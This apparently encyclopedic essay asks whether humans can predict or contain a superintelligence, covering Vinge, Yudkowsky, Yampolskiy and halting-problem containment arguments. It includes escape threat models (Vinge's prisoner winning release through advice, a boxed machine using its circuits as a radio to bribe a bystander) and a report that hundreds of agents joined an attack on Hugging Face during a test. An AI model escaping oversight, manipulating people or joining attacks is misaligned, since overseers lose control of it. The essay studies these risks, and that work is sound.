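# Whether humans can predict a superintelligence, and whether they can plan against one

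## The three claims and where they come from

A superintelligence is an agent that greatly exceeds the best human thinkers in nearly every field. An agent is anything that chooses its actions to bring about some result, which is its goal. Chess players, companies and chess programs are all agents. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about what would happen if somebody did. A recurring claim is that people could not foresee what such a mind would do. Some writers also claim that it might turn on humanity and hunt people down, and that nobody can avoid this or usefully prepare for it.

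The AI systems of 2026 fall short of the definition, though in some fields they are very strong: QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Open-ended research goes less well, and Kirgis and colleagues found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) that AI agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, only for the original researchers to reject both results. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, out of some 1,200 in a test of hacking skill, joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

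Three claims often appear together in this debate. The modelling claim is that humans cannot form any picture of a superintelligence that would let them work out what it will probably do. The pursuit claim is that a superintelligence might pursue humans and kill them. The futility claim is that the danger is unavoidable, or that planning against it is pointless. Any of the three could be true while the other two are false, but one can seem to lead to the next because an enemy that nobody understands sounds impossible to stop.

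A mind that nobody can model may be indifferent to people, fond of them, or busy with something that doesn't involve them. If anything, a strict version of the modelling claim counts against the pursuit claim, because saying that a superintelligence will probably hunt people is a prediction about its goals, and the strict version rules out such predictions. It allows us to say only that a superintelligence might hunt people, which is no better supported than any other behaviour. Nor does pursuit imply that the pursuer can't be modelled. A homing missile pursues its target, and its engineers can explain in detail how it will do so.

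The futility claim has two parts, that the danger is unavoidable and that planning is pointless, and they need different evidence. Whether the danger is unavoidable depends largely on whether governments, companies and researchers will build a superintelligence. Other people can model these groups tolerably well, and nobody has to understand a machine to refrain from building it. Planning doesn't always require understanding the threat either, since a householder can fit a good lock without knowing who will try the door. So one can grant that a superintelligence would be hostile and impossible to model and still deny futility. A danger can also be unavoidable even though it is well understood and involves no malice, as when the ageing Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

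Arguments that connect the claims rely on extra premises, which their proponents often leave unstated. Most of the disagreement is about these premises. The step from modelling to futility needs a premise such as "a plan works only if the planner can predict the opponent's moves". The step from modelling to pursuit needs a view about which goals such minds tend to have, and that view is already a small part of a model. The step from pursuit to futility assumes that a superintelligence that hunts people will exist whatever people do now, and that it will win.

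### From Turing to Vinge

People expected machines to take over before anyone argued that what followed would be impossible to predict. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Turing was making a forecast about a world with superior machines, not treating that world as unpredictable.

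The word "singularity" came into the subject through an obituary. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. In *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Later writers have read more into this sentence than it supports. It is Ulam's paraphrase of a conversation, and it does not mention thinking machines. It also concerns how much life will change rather than how much anyone can foresee, and people can foresee that a way of life will end. Von Neumann himself made forecasts, and Ulam remembered his guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War as mostly right, but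 his fear of another calamity straight after it as wrong.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition matters because it shows that he thought the outcome could go either way, but at least one online collection of his sayings omits it.

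Good is a useful figure here because he combined the three ideas in a way that the usual package does not allow. On prediction he was half a sceptic. He expected his own theory of the brain to explain the behaviour of the first ultraintelligent machine in part, while later machines would be the work of other machines, and who was he, he asked, to guess their principles? Foresight on this view fades from one generation of machines to the next and does not stop at a wall. On the danger he was blunt. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that the explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled the problem. And he thought that people could do something about it, namely give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He even opened the 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends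 on building such a machine early. (He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, which nobody did.)

The strongest language about unpredictability came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that this intelligence could arise in computers, in large networks together with their users, through close links between people and machines, or through biological improvements to the human brain. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The term "technological singularity"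 now means a supposed point at which machines smarter than humans begin to drive change and earlier forecasts no longer hold.

Part of Vinge's evidence for this came from his own trade. Writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known science, extrapolate from technology. Vinge wrote that they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to a future they couldn't know, and it wasn't far off. Even an empire of neighbouring planets seemed to belong after the human era.

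Earlier in his career, Vinge had faced the related problem of how to write a character cleverer than the author. He published "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966 and proposed a sequel about a human of superhuman intelligence, which the editor John W. Campbell rejected, saying that nobody can write such a story. *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025), which takes this anecdote from an overview by the writer Ted Chiang, calls Campbell's reasoning silly because he had printed stories about space travel decades before NASA existed and about atomic bombs before 1945. The comparison does not fully answer Campbell's objection, since a writer can describe a rocket without being able to fly, but a story about a genius seems to need some of the genius's actual ideas. The author can still say that the character won and leave out how. Readers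 accept this, which suggests that "cannot write such a mind" covers several different inabilities.

Vinge also thought that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was technically possible. His reason was competition, which is separate from the wall. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military and even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also did not believe that people could keep a superintelligence locked up. In his thought experiment, a person is confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to release. Vinge thought that building rules into the machine's mind would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than unrestricted rivals,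 and competition would favour the rivals.

Vinge describes a fair amount of what might lie behind the opaque wall. His prisoner argument is itself a prediction about a superintelligence. He does not know what the advice would be, but he is confident that the prisoner would want to get out and would manage it. He also guesses that such minds would share thoughts far faster than speech or writing allow, and that they might copy and merge parts of themselves.

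Vinge named human extinction as one possible outcome and thought it might not be the most frightening. He compared the possibilities to the ways people treat animals, and imagined human-level minds doing narrow jobs inside larger systems. He did not list being hunted among the possible fates. He also did not fully accept the futility claim, though he was certain that superintelligence would come. He wrote that humans are "the initiators" and are free to set the initial conditions, but admitted that the right nudge may be hard to identify, as with an avalanche.

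### The event horizon thesis

The event horizon thesis is the view that nothing useful can be predicted about the world after superintelligence arrives. The name refers to the boundary of a black hole, because light from beyond that boundary never reaches an outside observer. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the risks of advanced AI since around 2000. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he sorted talk of the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

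| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so people who extrapolate in straight lines expect too little change | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Only someone equally smart could know what such a mind would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable |
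| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds will build still smarter minds, in a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, like a nuclear chain reaction |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. The strong event horizon claim rules out forecasts of what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives. Extending a curve of computing power past that point to the year 2099 is such a forecast, and so is the strong intelligence explosion claim that progress will speed up sharply once superhuman minds exist. Yudkowsky placed himself and Good in the intelligence explosion school and listed Vinge as the advocate of the event horizon.

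That attribution is fair for the core claim but less fair for the strong one, given how much Vinge was willing to guess. He wrote that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking hard about the nature of minds that are more than merely fast, so he evidently thought some guesses were worth making. Still, others have taken up the strong claim. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has offered a proof of a related claim, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen each replied to Vinge on predictability. The usual argument, given in the entry on the thesis at the online forum LessWrong, is that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be one yourself, which you are not.

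### What a prediction can be about

How much that argument proves depends on what "predict" means. A model of an agent is a representation from which one can work out what the agent will probably do. This is the sense in which a dog owner has a model of the dog, not the sense in which AI companies call their products models. A model can be crude and need not reproduce the agent's thinking, but it is useful if its forecasts are better than guesses. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, made beforehand with some degree of confidence. It does not require certainty, since people predict one another without it.

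One can try to predict an agent's next action, its strategy (the general plan by which it picks actions as circumstances change), its goal, or the outcome (the state of the world once it has acted). Some of these can be much easier to predict than others. When a beginner plays chess against a strong program, an onlooker knows that the program's goal is checkmate and that the beginner will lose. The onlooker may have a vague idea of the program's strategy, such as winning a pawn and trading off the other pieces, but has little idea what its next move will be.

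Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the program has ten good moves, each of which beats this opponent 99 times in 100, and the onlooker has no idea which it will choose. The onlooker will guess the move correctly one time in ten, but can predict the result correctly 99 times in 100 without knowing the move, because all ten are equally likely to win. The result can also be harder to predict than the moves. Two evenly matched grandmasters may play a first dozen moves that any follower of the game could have predicted, while the result remains uncertain.

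Knowing an agent's goal is also different from knowing what will happen, since the agent may be unable to achieve it. Greater ability therefore makes some outcomes easier to predict if the observer knows the goal. If the observer doesn't know it, greater ability makes prediction harder, because a powerful agent can bring about a much wider range of results than a weak one.

The kind of superiority also matters. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a sped-up dog's mind would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog time. A fast human-like mind would have familiar motives and ways of reasoning, so people could model much of it but would be too slow to keep up. The modelling claim is more convincing for a strongly superhuman mind, whose strategies might rest on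 ideas no human has had.

The strong event horizon claim starts from the example that predicting the moves of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, requires playing chess at its level. It concludes that the future is "absolutely unpredictable", including strategies, goals and outcomes. Even if the example is right about moves, it does not show that strategies, goals or outcomes are unpredictable. Many people who could not have predicted Deep Blue's moves could have correctly predicted that it would beat them.

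## Whether only an equal could predict a superintelligence

The claim that only an equal could predict a superintelligence usually comes as a remark about Deep Blue. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned it into a proof. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions that an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. The proof takes up one short paragraph and works by contradiction, which means that it starts from the opposite of what he wants to establish and derives something impossible. The steps are:

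1. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person can accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person can then make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. So some person is as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, and the supposition must be false.

Yampolskiy also mentions Rice's theorem, which limits what any program can determine about programs in general, but his proof does not use it. The proof depends on inferring that anyone who can predict a superintelligence's decisions can also make them, and that anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.

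### How much the proof rules out

The proof starts from the supposition that somebody predicts the system accurately and consistently. Even if every step holds, refuting this shows only that every person will mispredict some of the system's decisions, not that anybody will mispredict most of them. Yampolskiy writes that statistical predictions can still be better than random, and that unpredictability only limits how good they can be. He expects the limit to matter most for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar domains, but the proof does not establish where it lies.

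The proof doesn't extend to partial prediction. Someone who predicts 90% of a superintelligence's decisions could make those same decisions, but might still be much less smart. In chess, for example, many moves are easy to guess, such as taking back a piece when the opponent has just taken one. Suppose a beginner correctly guesses 36 of an engine's 40 moves (a generous figure, made up for the example) and has to find the other four alone. The beginner may well lose a piece on one of those four, which is enough to lose the game against a good opponent. For the same reason, a high success rate is less reassuring than it sounds, since the decisions that the predictor misses may be the important ones.

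Chess statisticians measure this kind of partial agreement. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of slides on chess data, lists two measures of human players: how often they chose the engine's top move, and how often they chose that move or one of equal value. The two can differ because a position may offer several equally good moves. In such a position, even a player as strong as the engine could fail to guess which one it will pick.

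The proof isn't specific to superintelligence either. It applies equally to a town's lawyers, who cannot predict every argument the best lawyer among them will make, but know that she will argue for her client and can often guess her main points. Yampolskiy himself treats this kind of unpredictability as familiar. The developers of Deep Blue, of the quiz program IBM Watson and of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, did not know what their systems would decide at each turn, and could predict only that they would try to win. A superintelligence may be unpredictable in worse ways than these systems, but showing that would take a different argument.

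### More time, a copy, or another AI

Someone who can predict an agent's decisions can make the same decisions only if the predictions come in time. In a comment on *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, a reader asks whether a person couldn't predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. The reader concedes that this would take too long to be feasible. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its calculations.

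A person who works through Deep Blue's program on paper can predict its moves, which is a problem for the proof that only an equal could. If intelligence includes speed, this person predicts Deep Blue's decisions without being as intelligent as Deep Blue. If it doesn't, any patient clerk who can follow instructions is already Deep Blue's equal at chess, and it is strange to call a machine "smarter than any person". Either way, working on paper is too slow to help someone who has to react before the machine acts.

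Extra time to think may help ordinary humans less than one would expect. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines all the world's chess grandmasters playing together against AlphaZero, with a day for each move. The author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero. This is only an opinion, since nobody has run the experiment, but AlphaZero did decisively beat Stockfish, the leading chess program in 2017, after less than a day of training.

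A copy of the system raises a different problem for the proof. Somebody with an exact copy could predict the system's decision by giving the copy the same inputs, without understanding how it reached the decision. Similarly, chess players who cheat by consulting an engine on a phone can play at the engine's strength without being as good as the engine. Making the same decisions as a system therefore shows that someone is as smart as the system only if they reach those decisions unaided.

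Vinge's Principle, the claim that a less intelligent agent cannot predict every action of a more intelligent one, needs the same restriction. Arbital limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play, and its explanation says that someone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". With these limits the principle is very plausible, but it is much weaker than the claim that nobody could predict a superintelligence by any means.

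Using a copy would still be hard. The copy would need the same internal state as the original, the same information about the world, and any random numbers the original uses. It might also notice that it was the copy and behave differently, and it would be dangerous if the original was.

People could instead ask another AI to make the predictions. If that AI is less intelligent than the system it studies, Vinge's Principle also applies to it, so it will miss some decisions, though it may miss fewer than people would. An older chess engine, for example, will guess more of a new engine's moves than a novice will. If the AI is as intelligent as the system, it may predict the system well. But people then have to decide whether to believe its predictions, and it is a second superintelligence that could itself be dangerous.

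### Finding a good move and recognising one

A person who predicts an agent by asking what would serve its goal has to think of the right option. Judging an option that somebody else proposes can be much easier. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while with pencil and paper, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 is an answer. So people who could never have thought of a superintelligence's plan might still be able to tell whether it would work. That would be useful if the system had to submit its plans for approval.

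Recognising good options is also enough for prediction when there are only a few, because the predictor can test each one. A typical chess position allows only a few dozen legal moves, but they are hard to test because the value of a move depends on everything that might follow it. Possible factors of a very large number are easy to test, but there are far too many to try. Predicting by elimination requires both a short list of options and a good way to test them, and people may lack both when the agent acts in the world at large.

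### Unsure of the move, confident of the result

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident of the result it will reach, as when an onlooker expects a chess program to win but can't guess its next move. Yudkowsky developed the idea in blog posts in October 2008. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, he distinguished the surprises that come from an intelligent agent from the noise of a random number generator. A day later, in *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a highly intelligent chess player if one can't predict his moves.

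Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays far worse than either man. He would guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he could see, so in any given position he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change his forecasts of the moves, only how much probability he gives to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

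This example also counts against a rule of thumb in Yampolskiy's paper, that a predictor's surprise is roughly proportional to the difference in intelligence between predictor and agent. A weak player's forecasts don't reflect the difference between Kasparov and Mr. G, and a player who moved at random would probably surprise the weak player more often than either of them would.

One can put numbers on the contrast between moves and results. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability *p* of each possibility by log₂(1/*p*) and adds up the results. Take a novice who thinks that an engine will play one of five candidate moves and has no idea which, but is 99% confident that the engine will win:

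| What the novice is uncertain about | Calculation | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The next move | 5 × 0.2 × log₂(5) | 2.32 bits |
| Whether the engine wins | 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(100) | 0.08 bits |

The contrast grows over a whole game. If the novice is equally unsure about each of the engine's 40 moves, the uncertainties add up to about 93 bits, or some 9,000 trillion trillion possible sequences of engine moves. The uncertainty about the result is still 0.08 bits. The 99% comes from the record of past games, which chess players summarise in Elo ratings, and not from thinking about the moves.

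The moves of a chess game determine its result, so it seems odd that anyone could know more about the result than about the moves. Part of the explanation is that many different games end in a win for the engine. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows that this is not the whole explanation, using an imaginary player called RandomBlue. RandomBlue picks each move at random, with exactly the probabilities that the observer would give to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, yet the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

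The observer also reacts differently to surprises. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so if it plays one that looked poor, the observer has probably overlooked a strength in the move and should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays a move that looked poor, the random draw probably landed on a poor move, and the observer should expect to do better than before.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the difference in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is the chess engine Stockfish 17. People know the rules of chess but can't see all their consequences, and a better player sees more of them. A surprising move from such a player is therefore evidence about consequences the observer had missed. An observer who could follow every line of play to its end would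 already know these consequences and would learn nothing from the move.

They conclude that as an AI gets smarter, its success becomes easier to predict and its exact actions harder. But how hard the actions are to predict also depends partly on the observer and the task. A chess master may find another master's moves easier to guess than a beginner's, because the master can rule out bad moves that a beginner might play. And as Arbital notes, no agent can play better than humans in a domain so simple and closed that people already know the best play.

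### What the passenger knows

Yudkowsky's other example in *Belief in Intelligence* shows more clearly what someone needs to know to predict a result. A friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict the turn at any junction, but he can predict that they will arrive, even before he gets into the car and without knowing where in the city they are starting. To predict this, he has to believe that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a journey, and knows the city.

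One reader of the post objected that a pinball also ends up in the hole at the bottom by a path that nobody can calculate, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that somebody who knew the odds of each bounce could work out from them alone that the ball will reach the bottom, whereas nobody could work out from the odds of each of Kasparov's moves that he will win. A reader raised a more serious objection by comparing the driver with a thermostat. If somebody sets a thermostat to 20°C, one can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The reader found this unremarkable, because the thermostat switches the heating on and off in order to produce that temperature. This seems right, and it strengthens the basic point. People routinely predict results from goals, and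 they don't need to be as clever as the agent to do so.

This kind of prediction requires knowing the goal. Anyone can learn Stockfish's goal from the rules of chess, but a superintelligence's goal will be harder to learn. Yampolskiy observes that we may know even the overall goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. He also argues that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe. Someone could therefore predict correctly that a superintelligence will achieve its goal without knowing whether it will harm people in the process, which matters much more to those people than whether it succeeds.

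According to Arbital, this limitation means that anyone who builds an agent smarter than themselves has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will perceive, think or do. The designers can still reason about all its possible actions at once. For example, the designer of a lift can't know which buttons people will press, but can make sure that the doors stay shut between floors whatever they press. It is much less clear how far this kind of reasoning can go for a superintelligence.

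### Options that nobody thought of

In the calculation above, the novice assumed that the engine's next move was one of the five candidates, but an agent may do something that nobody has listed. In the weak form defined in *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds and can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, because the novice can't imagine everything it might play, but it is containable off the board, where the novice knows it won't knock over the pieces.

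An agent can be uncontainable in this sense without being smarter than people. Yudkowsky points out that an agent less competent than people overall might still come up with strange strategies by searching among options that people find hard to think about. Repeated baffling behaviour is therefore poor evidence of superior intelligence.

Strong cognitive uncontainability is an agent's ability to win by using options that humans could not recognise in advance as successful. The LessWrong entry *Strong uncontainability* gives the standard example of cooling a house. Somebody in the tenth century might suggest building in a cooler place or leading a stream through the living room, but would not think of air conditioning. Even with an exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to cool anything, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or how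 electricity can drive a compressor. Checking a solution is no longer easier than finding one, as it was with 83 × 97, because the people checking lack the facts they would need.

An observer who leaves an option like this off the list in effect gives it a probability of zero, so if the agent chooses it, the observer's surprise, log₂(1/*p*), is infinite. A sensible observer therefore reserves some probability for "something I haven't thought of". With 10% reserved, the surprise at such a choice is only log₂(10), or 3.32 bits. The observer still doesn't know what the agent will do, but the forecast no longer depends on the list being complete.

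*Strong uncontainability* gives two kinds of argument for expecting superintelligences to have such options. The first is that some domains, such as human psychology, are rich and poorly understood. The tricks people have already found for exploiting human psychology were often very surprising, so there are probably more to find. The second extrapolates from history. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of people in the twentieth, though both were the same species, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to have found all the true laws of the universe.

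The historical argument is good evidence that the list of known options is incomplete. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because the tenth and twentieth centuries differ mostly in accumulated knowledge. People in the tenth century had much the same brains as people in the twentieth, and a good teacher could presumably have explained compressors to them. Even without the explanation, they could have predicted, for instance, that their descendants would want cool houses in summer and would have them if they became rich and skilful enough.

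Some domains, however, seem well understood. In the entry's example, even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals, because people know the rules of chemistry in great detail and know where these rules come from. Another argument uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that people see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. The absence of visitors would be even harder to explain if undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, so it is some evidence against such physics. The entry reasonably calls this evidence weak, since the silence has many possible explanations.

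The argument from chemistry is better, but people who know a domain well can only say what an agent can't do within it, not whether the agent can get the same result by other means. A chemist in 1850 who said that nobody could make gold out of other metals would have been right about chemical reactions, but physicists have since done it with nuclear reactions. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about noughts and crosses, where the best player in the world can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. That holds as long as the player is confined to the game, but a machine that managed to reach the internet by using its own circuits as a radio could offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

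### Whether the gap could be one of kind

The tenth-century householder could have learned what an air conditioner does, but perhaps people could not learn what a superintelligence knows, however patiently it explained. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that property or theory. His example was the connection between the brain and consciousness, which he thought humans were probably unable to understand even though nothing about it is supernatural. He saw no reason to expect human minds, which evolved like any others, to be able to grasp everything.

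A dog can learn that the lead means a walk, but nobody can explain vaccination to it, because it can't form the concepts of a virus, immunity or next year. If a superintelligence were as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, people might likewise be unable to form the concepts needed to understand its reasons.

The comparison with dogs supports less than it seems to, because dogs predict people rather well in matters that concern them, such as meals, walks and who is about to leave the house. A difference in kind therefore doesn't rule out prediction. But a dog at the vet's can foresee the needle and not the benefit. If it drew conclusions about motives, it would probably conclude that its owner had brought it there to be hurt. A creature that lacks the relevant concepts may foresee an action correctly and still be badly mistaken about the goal. This is a reason to doubt that humans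 could predict a superintelligence from its goals alone.

The physicist David Deutsch (2011) rejects the comparison, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans can understand anything that anybody can explain. A general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch argues that brains are computers of this kind. He adds that people can create new explanations, an ability that he thinks has no degrees, so humans have it, dogs don't, and there is no higher level. If he is right, a superintelligence could think faster than people and hold more in memory, but it could not have ideas that people are unable in principle to understand.

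Being able to compute what a mind does may not be enough to understand it. *Strong uncontainability* grants that people could trivially follow any mind by simulating it with rules and external storage, but asks whether they might still be unable to understand what it was doing, as a chimpanzee can't understand an air conditioner. Someone who spent a lifetime carrying out such a simulation on paper might be like the clerk who works through Deep Blue's calculations and never learns to play chess. Deutsch's better evidence is that human science has gone far beyond anything evolution could have prepared people for. But the record of science contains only what people managed to understand, so anything they can't understand would be missing from it. McGinn's evidence has the opposite weakness, since people may fail at a problem for centuries merely because it is hard. Humans can understand some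 superhuman ideas, since researchers have already taught grandmasters a few of AlphaZero's chess concepts.

Who is right may not matter much for prediction. Suppose that Deutsch is right, that a superintelligence bases a plan on an argument ten million pages long, and that an educated person could follow each page in three minutes. Reading eight hours a day, that person would finish in about 171 years. A large team could divide up the pages, but each member would understand only a fragment, and somebody would still have to see how the fragments fit together. A summary that people could trust would help, but they would have to take whatever it left out on faith. If the superintelligence carries out its plan next week, people who could in principle have understood the argument would be hardly better able to predict its actions than people who never could.

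## What theorems about computation and prediction prove

Some limits on prediction hold however clever the predictor is. Theorems about what computer programs can determine about other programs establish these limits, and several writers have used them to argue that nobody could predict or contain a superintelligence. The theorems are sound, but what follows from them is disputed.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

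A program that adds two numbers soon stops, or "halts". A program whose last instruction is "go back to the start" runs forever. It can be hard to tell whether a longer program will halt, and running it may not give the answer, because a program that is still going after a year may halt tomorrow. The halting problem is to find one method that takes any program and any input and always correctly determines whether the program will halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such method.

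To see why, suppose somebody has written a checker that solves the problem. Somebody else can then write a program, Contrary, with the checker inside it. Contrary reads the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program halts when it gets its own text as input. If the checker returns "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop, and if the checker returns "runs forever", Contrary halts. So when Contrary gets its own text, the checker's answer is wrong either way. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with all programs down the side and their texts along the top, Contrary differs from each program at that program's entry on the diagonal.

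In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about which outputs a program gives for which inputs. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. One example is whether a program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should. Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than a thousand lines, and these may be easy to answer.

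### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the halting problem to argue that no program can reliably tell whether a superintelligence will harm people. In a preprint of 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues had set out the argument as follows:

1. Take any program T and any input, and ask whether T halts on that input.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T, sealed off from the outside world, and then runs a routine that harms humans.
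3. HaltHarm harms humans if T halts. If T doesn't halt, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful routine.
4. A harm checker that was right about every program would be right about HaltHarm, and its answer would reveal whether T halts.
5. No program can reveal this for every T and every input, so no harm checker is right about every program.

The argument assumes that the machine can run any program a computer can run, and that at least one of the things it can do would harm people. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop connected to something dangerous meets both conditions, so the theorem has little to do with superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues more or less admit this. They point out that people run billions of programs without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, and are confident for all practical purposes that it won't. They doubt that anyone could be as confident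 about a superintelligence. They may be right, but that would be because such a machine is so capable and adaptable, which the theorem doesn't assume.

The proof ties harm to an arbitrary calculation. For example, a machine could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and release poison gas if it finds one. Whether such a number exists has been an open question since 1742, so nobody knows whether the machine would ever release the gas. But a safety inspector doesn't need to know this to forbid switching it on.

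### One program and every program

The theorem proves that every checker is wrong about some program. It doesn't follow that there is a program nobody can check, let alone that a given superintelligence is one. Anybody can prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will harm no one. Even for a baffling program, the correct answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial checkers, "always answer yes" and "always answer no", is right about it. People may not know which one, but that is ordinary ignorance, which more work may resolve.

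Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers. Among very simple imaginary computers with the same number of internal states, a busy beaver is one that writes the most marks on a tape before it halts. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the best machine known with five states halted after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 rivals remained that nobody could prove would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every remaining case and proved that the record stands. So people can sometimes answer all the instances of an undecidable question that they care about. But the difficulty grows fast with the number of states. One machine with six states runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it halts.

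The theorems also allow a checker that answers "don't know" about some programs, which can be useful if people run only the programs it approves. It would reject the gas machine and probably many harmless programs too. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a recent preprint, claims that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". An infallible checker never approves a dangerous system, a complete one recognises every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a practical amount of time. This claim doesn't rule out an incomplete checker, but such a checker might reject every system powerful enough to be worth having.

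Another reply is that real computers have limited memory, whereas Turing's proof assumes no limit. A machine with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states, so it must eventually halt or repeat itself, and a big enough computer could in principle find out which. This helps little in practice because 2^M is enormous even for a small M. It also doesn't make a general checker possible, since Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to cover the class of all finite machines.

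Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of impossibility theorems, from Arrow's on voting to Foster and Young's on predicting rational players. They conclude that results like the undecidability of the halting problem rule out only 100% guarantees. They mark Yampolskiy's own proof that superintelligence is unpredictable as not rigorous, and agree that it leaves room for imperfect predictions.

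### Machines that always halt

Engineers already prove properties of programs they design for verification, such as software for scheduling trains. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these techniques work only for very restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would take the state of the whole world as input. That is a fair point about today's techniques, but it doesn't prove that future techniques will have the same limits.

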